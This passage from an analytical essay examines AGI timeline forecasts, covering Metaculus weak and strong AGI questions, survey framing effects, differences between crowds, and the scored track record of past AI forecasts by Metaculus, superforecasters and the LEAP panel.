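The number of forecasters has grown from about 20 to about 1,800, and the newcomers may not think like the earlier ones. In the month before 12 April 2022, it rose from 284 to 354. A commenter on Leong's post said that about 60 of the new forecasters had joined in the last few days. He suspected that a surge of attention had brought in people who were panicking or following the crowd, but allowed that they might have thought carefully about the new papers.

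Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers could plausibly have lowered the median by years even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind. If Metaculus used its present formula at the time, and only the 70 newcomers forecast that month, they would have had about seven-eighths of the total weight.

Basil Halperin, another commenter there, pointed out that in a real-money market a price move would be informative whether it came from old traders changing their views or from new ones arriving. The newcomers are risking money, and anyone who thinks they are wrong can profit by betting against them. On Metaculus, an existing forecaster who disagrees with the newcomers can only submit a new forecast of her own.

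The same arithmetic applies to the rise in autumn 2026. The by-2030 probability was 60% in June, when Metaculus listed about 1,700 forecasters. It listed about 1,800 in October. Because these counts are rounded, anywhere from a handful to almost 200 people could have joined. If 57 newcomers had submitted the newest forecasts, they would have half the weight, and an average forecast of 92% among them could raise the overall probability to 76%. With 186 newcomers, the average would only need to be 78%. It is more likely that many existing users updated their forecasts after the September news, but the published figures are consistent with either explanation.

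Metaculus could remove the effect of newcomers by publishing a second series that follows a fixed group, such as everyone who forecast both before July and after September 2026. This group would have its own bias, because the people who come back are probably those who follow AI most closely. But if its estimate moved about as far as the whole crowd's, changes in who was forecasting would probably explain little of the movement.

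### Whether the forecast moves too much

A forecaster should change her probabilities in response to news, even if the changes make her forecast look unreliable. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) works out how much movement to expect from a rational forecaster, even if we don't know what evidence she saw.

They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Once the question resolves, no uncertainty is left, so the expected total movement is

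E[Σ (change in p)²] = p(1 − p)

where p is the starting probability. At 72% this is 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20.

Their example uses two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 100% or 0%. The movement is then 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

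The result follows from the fact that a rational forecaster can't expect her probability to move in a particular direction. If she expected it to be higher next month, she should raise it now. So if p′ is her next probability, its expected value is p, and

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

The right-hand side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps until resolution gives the total.

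We can apply this test to the weak AGI forecast. From August 2025 to October 2026, the by-2030 probability went from 72% to 60% to 76%. The movement is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.040, while uncertainty fell by 0.019, from 0.202 to 0.182. The forecast therefore moved about twice as much as we would expect on average from its fall in uncertainty. If we start from the 62% in the oldest copies instead, the movement is 0.045 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.053, so the forecast moved slightly less than expected. Because the result depends on the starting date, it is weak evidence either way.

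A single series can show irrational movement only if the movement is very large, because the rule applies to averages and any one path can be unusual. For a starting probability of 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. The 16-point swing in autumn 2026 added about 0.026, so the forecast would need about 50 swings of that size to reach even 1.31. It could still fail the test before 2030, since later changes can only add to the total. But it can't fail for moving too little, because a quiet series is always compatible with rational updating.

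More frequent readings would reveal swings that the table misses, but they would also add noise. Suppose that random changes in who forecasts give each day's figure an independent error of about two percentage points. Each daily change then includes the errors from two days, which add 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 to the expected movement. Over 14 months that comes to about 0.34, more than the 0.20 expected in total from a rational forecaster who starts at 72%, so the crowd would look irrational even if every member updated perfectly. The test also assumes that the event being forecast stays the same, but Metaculus has edited this question.

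A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far it can reasonably move. Dates have no such bounds, so this limit doesn't apply to the dramatic swings in the median. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when someone reports only an expected value, any sequence of changes can be rational. Medians can be just as erratic. If a forecaster puts 49% before 2030 and 51% after 2050, moving two percentage points from the later dates to the earlier ones makes her median more than 20 years earlier.

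As a rough check on the rise since 2021, suppose Metaculus's by-2030 probability was 15% in October of that year, when its median was 2047. A rational forecaster at 15% has at most a 15/76 ≈ 20% chance of ever reaching 76%, since otherwise her average future probability would be above 15%. Either the 2021 crowd started too low or it saw a rise that had at most a one-in-five chance, and we can't tell which from one question.

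Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, prices for sports matches moved about as much as they should, excluding very short-term changes that looked like trading noise.

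The size of the error may depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths and asked them to update from 50%. People overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. In the fitted model, perceived strength is 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the true strength in log odds. A signal that should raise the probability from 50% to 52% raises it to about 53%, while one that should raise it to 90% raises it to only about 83%.

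The same researchers found this pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and each piece of news was weak evidence about it, and too little near the end. If AGI forecasters behave similarly, the median's swings between 2032 and 2047 in the question's first two years were probably overreactions, because any single model release was weak evidence about an event decades away. In autumn 2026 the median was less than a year away, so the same pattern would suggest that the crowd moved too little. The comparison is loose, though, because a match ends within hours and everybody agrees on the final score.

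## Why different crowds give different figures

The weak AGI forecast has moved by decades since 2020, and the crowds also differ by decades at any one time. Recent medians run from 2027 to 2050, and one survey question has a median of 2098. Much of the spread arises because the crowds are forecasting events that are defined differently.

The LEAP panel forecasts whether and when a commercially available AI system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.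 The median expert said 80%, and if it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to judge whether this is feasible, even if nobody adopts it, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) puts the chance of HLMI at 50% by 2042. For a similar question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% year was 2098.

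| Event | Crowd and date of answers | 50% chance by | Chance before 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak AGI | About 1,800 Metaculus users, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 76% |
| Strong AGI question | About 1,900 Metaculus users, October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 42% |
| A company announces AGI | Kalshi traders, June 2026 | | 71% |
| Most LEAP panelists agree AGI exists | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | about 5% |
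| The same | LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| HLMI (every task) | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | about 17% in the 2023 survey |
| Every occupation | The same survey | 2098 | under 10% in the 2023 survey |

Two of the figures in the last column need explaining. The LEAP experts' 25% chance by 2039 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that AGI does arrive this century gives an unconditional chance of about 20%. Spreading that evenly over the 13 years from the survey gives about 5% before 2030. The same correction moves their median from 2050 to about 2057, which is the better date to compare with Metaculus because its curves include the possibility that AGI never comes. These numbers are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

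The 17% for HLMI falls between the 2023 survey's estimates of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2031. The 2024 figure is probably somewhat higher, since the median date is five years earlier.

Definitions often change when people repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes HLMI as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. In a footnote to its own post, the Forecasting Research Institute says that AGI must beat "the top human performance", which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

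### What the strong question adds

Much the same people probably answer both Metaculus questions, so the difference between the two forecasts should come mainly from the criteria. A copy of the strong AGI question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows most of the criteria. A single system has to be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions designed to unmask it;
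- assemble a model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, when given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each;
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus gives a median of 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. Interpolating between the lower quartile and the median gives a 42% probability before 2030, 34 points below the figure for weak AGI.

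The exam questions contribute little to this difference, because OpenAI's GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on them in 2024. AI models have also improved quickly at programming, so the difference comes mainly from the Turing test and the robot.

The forecasts of October 2025 help to distinguish them. Metaculus users expected an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test about 19 months after weak AGI. The median for the strong AGI question was June 2033, another 49 months later. Robotics most likely explains most of those 49 months, although few people had forecast the Turing test.

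A single system has to meet every criterion, so forecasters can think the full set is unlikely to be met before 2030 without thinking a robot is unlikely to build the car by then. If two criteria were independent and each had a 65% chance of being met, the chance of meeting both would be only 42%. In practice the two are related, since faster AI progress would help with both, but the combination can still be unlikely.

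The choice of definition has had a steady effect on the probability. In August 2025, Metaculus gave a median of July 2032 for the strong question, which implies about a 36% chance before 2030, compared with 72% for weak AGI. The gap was 36 points then and 34 in October 2026, while the gap between the medians fell from 63 months to 38. Someone following only the medians would think that forecasters had come to see the two events as much closer together.

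### How the question is asked

Whether a survey asks for the chance of HLMI within 20 years or for the number of years until the chance reaches 50% has a large effect on the forecasts it gets. A consistent person's answers should agree, because both questions are about the same curve of probability over time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the second of which had 2,778 respondents. A randomly chosen half gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 10, 20 and 40 years away. Each person kept the same format throughout. In 2023, the first group's combined answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Because the formats were assigned at random,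 differences of opinion between the groups can't easily explain the gap.

The raw answers show the same doubling. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and listed the median response to each question.

| Chance of HLMI | Median answer when asked for a year | When asked for a probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 years away | 10% at 10 years |
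| 50% | 20 years away | 50% at 40 years |

The people asked for a probability gave a median of 30% at 20 years, so the format alone changed the answer by about 20 percentage points. The survey's headline date combines both groups. It would have been roughly 2040 with one format and 2057 with the other.

Prediction-market questions have fixed deadlines, so the survey result suggests their traders might give lower probabilities than people asked for a date. But Metaculus forecasters see their whole probability curve and can check what it implies for 2030, which survey respondents couldn't do. Nobody seems to have compared the two formats on a forecasting platform using the same AGI question.

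The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger: 69 years in 2023, with 50% dates of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they note that respondents answered the occupations question after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job that is hard to automate probably makes full automation seem further away. For the tasks question, respondents also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, but that difference seems too small to explain a 69-year gap.

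LEAP's panelists predict what the panel will say, which adds another complication. A panelist may expect a qualifying system in 2035 but think the other panelists will take several more years to agree that it qualifies. Such questions are easy to misreport. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the organisers had presented predictions about other panelists' answers as probabilities of the event, and the institute corrected its report.

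Some polls don't ask for probabilities. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The total, about 47%, is the share of researchers who gave those answers, not the probability of AGI by late 2028. If every researcher thought there was a 60% chance of AGI within two years, all of them might choose an answer within that period, and the poll would show 100%.

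The figures also depend on how answers are combined. The 2023 respondents' median probability of HLMI within ten years was 10%, but their mean was 18.3% because a minority gave high probabilities. AI Impacts averages respondents' distributions, as Metaculus probably does, whereas the LEAP figures are medians. If LEAP's experts are similarly divided, averaging their answers would give a figure higher than 5%.

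### Who answers

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is close have more reason to choose questions about it. A similar effect is easier to see in a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, whose median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to consider AI safety urgent, so they rarely become leaders in the field. The respondents' dates are therefore very likely earlier than those of AI researchers in general.

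The size of this effect on Metaculus is unknown, since we have no record of what users thought before they joined. Sceptics also have a reason to take part, because they can earn points if the crowd is too optimistic.

AI Impacts tries to prevent self-selection by writing to every author it can contact from six leading publication venues, paying people who respond, and describing the subject only vaguely. The 2023 invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress". Even so, 15% responded that year. In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

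The known gaps in the survey's sample mostly suggest that its dates are too late. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that they expected HLMI earlier than others did. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. The sample is small, and explosive growth is a different subject from the date of HLMI, but including more company researchers would probably have made the survey's median earlier than 2042.

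Metaculus users were already far more optimistic than the surveyed researchers two months after the survey, so the survey's age is a weaker explanation for the difference than it seems. A copy of the strong AGI question from around February 2025 had a median of 4 April 2030, according to Metaculus, which implies about a 48% chance before 2030. By October 2026, when the survey answers were almost two years old, that chance had fallen to 42%.

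LEAP's organisers choose its panel. The early waves included 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, as well as computer scientists and people from industry. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from uncertainty within each person's own forecasts. With that much disagreement, a different choice of experts could give a noticeably different result.

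We can isolate the effect of the crowd by comparing two groups' answers to the same question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. But on LEAP's AGI question, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than the experts. The difference between the two groups changes with the subject, so we can't correct a forecast by adding or subtracting a few years based on who made it.

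### Checking forecasts against each other

If one event can't happen without another, it can't be the more likely of the two, whatever happens with AI. So an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one, but some of Kalshi's contracts broke this rule. A question that asks when the event will happen can't break it, because the cumulative probability never falls as the date gets later.

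A similar check applies to definitions. We would expect weak AGI to be at least as likely as strong AGI by any given date, and the Metaculus forecasts satisfy this at all three quartiles as well as for 2030. If strong AGI always implied weak AGI, we could also divide one probability by the other:

0.42 / 0.76 ≈ 55%

A forecaster's probability for strong AGI by 2030 divided by her probability for weak AGI by 2030 would be the chance that the harder criteria are met before 2030, given that the easier ones are. If the result is 55% and she finds that too high for a system that has to include robotics, she should lower her strong AGI forecast or raise her weak AGI forecast.

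Technically, a system could meet the strong criteria without meeting the weak ones. For example, a robot that can build a model Ferrari could very likely learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, but it might never do so.

The AI Impacts survey does much worse on this kind of check. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet the 2024 survey's date for it is 56 years later. The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no respondent necessarily contradicted herself. But at least one of the dates must be a poor guide to what researchers would believe if they considered both questions, so quoting 2042 alone as the date AI researchers expect is misleading.

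The two forecasts for 2030 that differ most are the 76% chance of weak AGI from Metaculus users and the 5% chance of LEAP's AGI from LEAP's panel. One person could also hold both consistently if she believed that AI will soon pass four short tests but take much longer to outperform the best professionals in every office job. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much the two crowds disagree about AI. To find out, we would have to ask Metaculus users LEAP's question, or LEAP's panel the weak AGI question.

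### When sites agree

Kalshi's 71% for an AGI announcement and Metaculus's 76% for weak AGI are probabilities of different events, so they do not confirm each other.

Even when crowds forecast the same event, forecasters can copy each other. For example, traders on the Manifold market that mirrors the Metaculus strong AGI question can look up the Metaculus forecast. Some people also influence several crowds. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and writes about AGI forecasts in articles that forecasters on other sites can read.

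Copying between sites brings their figures closer together but makes their agreement less informative. Suppose two sites make independent forecasts, each with a typical error of 20 percentage points. They would typically differ by about 28 points, and their average would have a typical error of about 14. Now suppose the second site's figure is 70% the first site's forecast and 30% its own. The two figures would typically differ by only 8.5 points, but the typical error of their average would rise to about 17.

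Crowds can also move together without copying each other, because they follow the same news. 80,000 Hours found that all five types of experts it reviewed had shortened their estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. Each group may have independently recognised the same strong evidence, or all of them may have overreacted to it.

The AI Impacts respondents may be more independent, because few of them follow the subject closely. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The respondents had presumably looked at Metaculus less, but they had also thought less about the question.

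### Combining several questions into one date

Some websites combine AGI forecasts into a single date or range. The result depends heavily on which questions they include, so it can change even if no forecaster's opinion does. Averaging the probabilities from the weak AGI, strong AGI and LEAP questions gives a 41% chance of AGI before 2030, or 59% without LEAP. Averaging the three median dates gives 2036, or 2029 without LEAP.

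It is also unclear what event the 41% refers to. It would be the right probability for someone about to pick one of the three definitions at random, but readers rarely want to know that.

Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* may mix forecasts from two Metaculus questions. It gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030–2045, based on expert forecasts and prediction markets, but also cites a Metaculus median of November 2027, which is earlier than that range. That date matches the weak AGI question, though the page calls the event simply AGI. The page also says the Metaculus forecast has dropped to five years, but November 2027 was less than two years away at the page's last edit in January 2026. The five-year figure may come from the strong AGI question, for which the wiki's saved copy from March gives September 2032.

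Combining questions makes more sense when they are different wordings of roughly the same event. Adamczewski combines the tasks and occupations questions from the 2023 survey, using medians instead of means, and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that this is an improvement, but it prevents people from quoting only the earlier date, which he found they do far more often than quoting the later one. He also recommends giving two points on the curve instead of just the median year. The case for combining doesn't extend to weak and strong AGI, which are different events because only strong AGI requires a robot that can assemble a car.

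## How past forecasts about AI have scored

Nobody can score the weak AGI forecast until the question resolves, but many other AI forecasts have outcomes. Up to 2023, the Metaculus crowd did somewhat better on AI than simple guessing, and its errors went in both directions. Since then, most groups of forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, at least on standard tests. The opposite has happened with the weak AGI question, where the crowd has twice given an even chance of weak AGI by a date that then passed without a resolution.

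### Metaculus's record in 2021

By July 2021, seven of the 41 Metaculus questions that asked when something would happen in AI had resolved. Six of the seven events came before the crowd's median date, and five of those came before its lower quartile. But the first questions to resolve will usually make it look as if forecasters expect too little progress, because an event they expected in 2035 could have resolved by 2021 only if it came 14 years early.

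A fairer check includes the questions that were still open. The table groups all 41 questions by the probability the crowd gave, a quarter of the way through each question's life, that the event would happen by July 2021.

| Chance of happening by July 2021 | Questions | Resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The forecasts for the 11 questions in the first three rows implied at least 5.75 resolutions, but there were four. If anything, the crowd expected too many resolutions. This evidence is weak, though, because users' comments suggest that one more question in the first row should have resolved.

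Forecasts on the yes-or-no questions erred in the same direction. Forty-one of these questions asked whether some development would happen by a deadline, usually a few months away. The forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, but a slow year for AI would affect many of them at once, so the result is less surprising than that. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly the score expected if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated, so a Brier score can look right even when forecasts tend to err in one direction.

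The crowd was more clearly at fault on questions about quantities, such as the number of papers on a topic, where it was much too confident. Of 16 answers, eight suggested faster progress than expected and eight slower, but only two fell between the crowd's quartiles, where half should have been. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%.

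### Better than guessing, but by how much

In 2023, Metaculus scored all of its resolved AI questions, partly to answer a critic who had called its performance "near chance". The analysis covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about dates or quantities. It scores the date and quantity questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a forecast curve as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the answer be below x?") and averages their Brier scores. Lower Brier and CRPS scores are better.

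| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Dates and quantities (CRPS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction, since discontinued | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Saying 50%, or spreading probability evenly | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The critic's figure was 0.237, from a smaller set of the questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.207 on questions to which she gave 29% or 71%, so even a very good forecaster can score close to 0.25 when the questions are hard.

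Metaculus also simulated outcomes for the 64 questions many times, assuming that each event's probability was exactly the community prediction, and scored the crowd on each set. In nearly a quarter of the runs, this perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than the actual 0.207. That score is therefore compatible with either perfect calibration or quite a lot of miscalibration, and 64 questions are too few to tell which.

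The 50% baseline is also easy to beat. In a similar set of AI questions from the same period, about 36.5% of the events happened. Someone who knew that rate in advance and forecast it for every question would have scored 0.232. The community prediction also beat that score, but by a smaller margin.

The CRPS result is more relevant here because the weak AGI question is about a date. The crowd easily beat its baseline on this measure, but the baseline is weak. It spreads probability evenly over a range that the question's author chose, and for a question that runs to 2200, almost any sensible curve would do better. One of the analysts commented that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst date and quantity questions. Metaculus warned that the set included questions about laws, funding and company strategy, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular AI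 question.

### How accuracy changes with distance

Most of the forecasts in those averages were made fairly close to the outcome. Metaculus's track-record page in 2023 gave Brier scores for yes-or-no forecasts made further ahead.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus prediction, AI | Community, all topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
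| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

A year ahead, the community prediction on AI questions did slightly worse than saying 50% every time. With only 13 questions, a single 80% forecast turning out right instead of wrong would have lowered the average score from 0.254 to 0.208. The rows also contain different questions, since only those that were open for a year can appear in the one-year row.

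On the same 13 questions, Metaculus's old aggregate, which gave more weight to users with good records, scored 0.107, better than the community aggregate. Across all topics the two methods were nearly equal, so good forecasters may have known a lot more than the average user about AI in particular. The published figure for weak AGI comes from the community method, which did worse on these questions. But the community method did better on dates and quantities, scoring 0.096 against 0.103, so it isn't clear that the old method would have improved the weak AGI forecast.

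Questions whose forecasts moved a lot also tended to end with worse scores. Across 1,374 Metaculus questions, the correlation between total movement and the Brier score was 0.26. For the 33 AI questions it was 0.28, but with so few questions that could easily be chance. The correlation probably arises because surprising events make a question harder to forecast and also lead people to update more, not because frequent updating makes forecasts worse. The weak AGI forecast has moved by decades, so it seems to be one of the harder questions.

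### A tournament with prize money

The funder Open Philanthropy published a more detailed study in July 2023. In 2019 it had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, which paid prizes for good forecasts. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

The study uses a log score to rate the last forecast before each question closed. Zero means the forecast did no better than spreading probability evenly over the range, and each additional point means twice as much probability density on the right answer. The tournament average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. The tournament crowd therefore typically put about 1.6 times as much density on the right answer as an even spread would, while the typical figure for the whole site was 4.5 times.

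The comparison is a little harsh, as a Metaculus employee pointed out. Many of the tournament questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual for the site, so the last forecasts were based on less information. But within the tournament, forecasts with a wait of about two years scored no worse than those with a wait of less than a year. That conflicts with the pattern in the table above, and neither set is big enough to settle whether longer waits make scores worse.

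About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat an even spread. This may be better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecaster can lose to an even spread quite often. Suppose you forecast the sum of two dice and give each total its exact probability. An even spread gives each of the 11 totals 9.1%, which is more than the true chance of a 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12. Your forecast would beat it only when one of the other totals came up, which happens two times out of three.

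Over all 69 questions, the forecasts leaned neither way. By category, however, they did:

- progress on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, was faster than forecast;
- growth in computing power and in the number of research papers was slower than forecast;
- economic indicators were slightly lower than forecast, but by so little that chance could explain it.

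The pattern could partly be an accident. The worst misses on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining probably explain. The number of new papers in six months depends a lot on conference deadlines. The benchmark result was more convincing, and the analyst was about 80% confident that Metaculus had really underestimated progress on benchmarks. He thought forecasters might already have learned from it.

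Top Metaculus forecasters and people who worked on AI safety were invited to an earlier, smaller contest in late 2019 and early 2020. On 11 questions about dates and quantities, their average score was 1.77, far above the tournament's 0.70, and their forecasts showed no bias in either direction. Their questions may have been easier, but selecting the forecasters may also have raised the score.

Nearly all of these outcomes came before GPT-4's release or within a few months of it, so they don't show how accurate the present crowd is. Nobody seems to have published a comparable score for the AI questions that Metaculus resolved in 2025 and 2026. The newer evidence comes mostly from other groups.

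### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some of these people were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

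Four of those were about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
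| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four misses count as one mistake, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, and anyone who doubted that would have missed them all. It was still a large mistake, and the people with the best general forecasting record erred most.

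The participants expected too much from climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

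Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend line. This is a reason to be cautious about expecting a crowd to notice a turning point, though many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

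The tournament also included a question about AGI by 2030, which resolves yes if the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, and the question is still open. We can't use the resolved questions to decide which group to trust on it, because participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the long-run risks they were asked about.

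### LEAP's forecasts were overtaken within months

The LEAP panel began in 2025, when everyone could see how earlier forecasters had gone wrong. Its benchmark forecasts were still too low.

| What LEAP forecast | When | Median forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 2025 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
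| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

The first row shows the clearest miss. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed 90% more than three years early. Scores rose from about 40% to 94% in nine months. A correction to the test may explain some of that rise, but it can't explain most of it. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original problems with a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), after finding errors in 42% of them. Where the error was in the answer key, correct answers had been marked wrong.

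The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is less reliable than it looks because, as a reader noted, the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved at most a few that no model had solved before. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. He and the institute may have used different versions of the test. On either figure, AI had reached the experts' forecast for 2030 within weeks.

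The time horizon in the third row is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Panelists expected it to double by the end of the year, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, it doubled before the survey closed. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours could still have been right if progress had then almost stopped for more than seven months.

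Mathematics produced the biggest surprises. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. An AI seems to have done so in September 2026. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

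### Todd's scores for several groups

Todd's October 2026 article compares forecasts over 18 months by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and Todd himself. He judges that superforecasters and the public were the most mistaken and experts somewhat better, but that all three groups expected slower progress than occurred. He considers company leaders a little too optimistic, and estimates that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

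His own forecasts show how large the errors have been. As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% at the end of 2025. Three of his five formal forecasts are within his stated ranges so far, and two were much too low.

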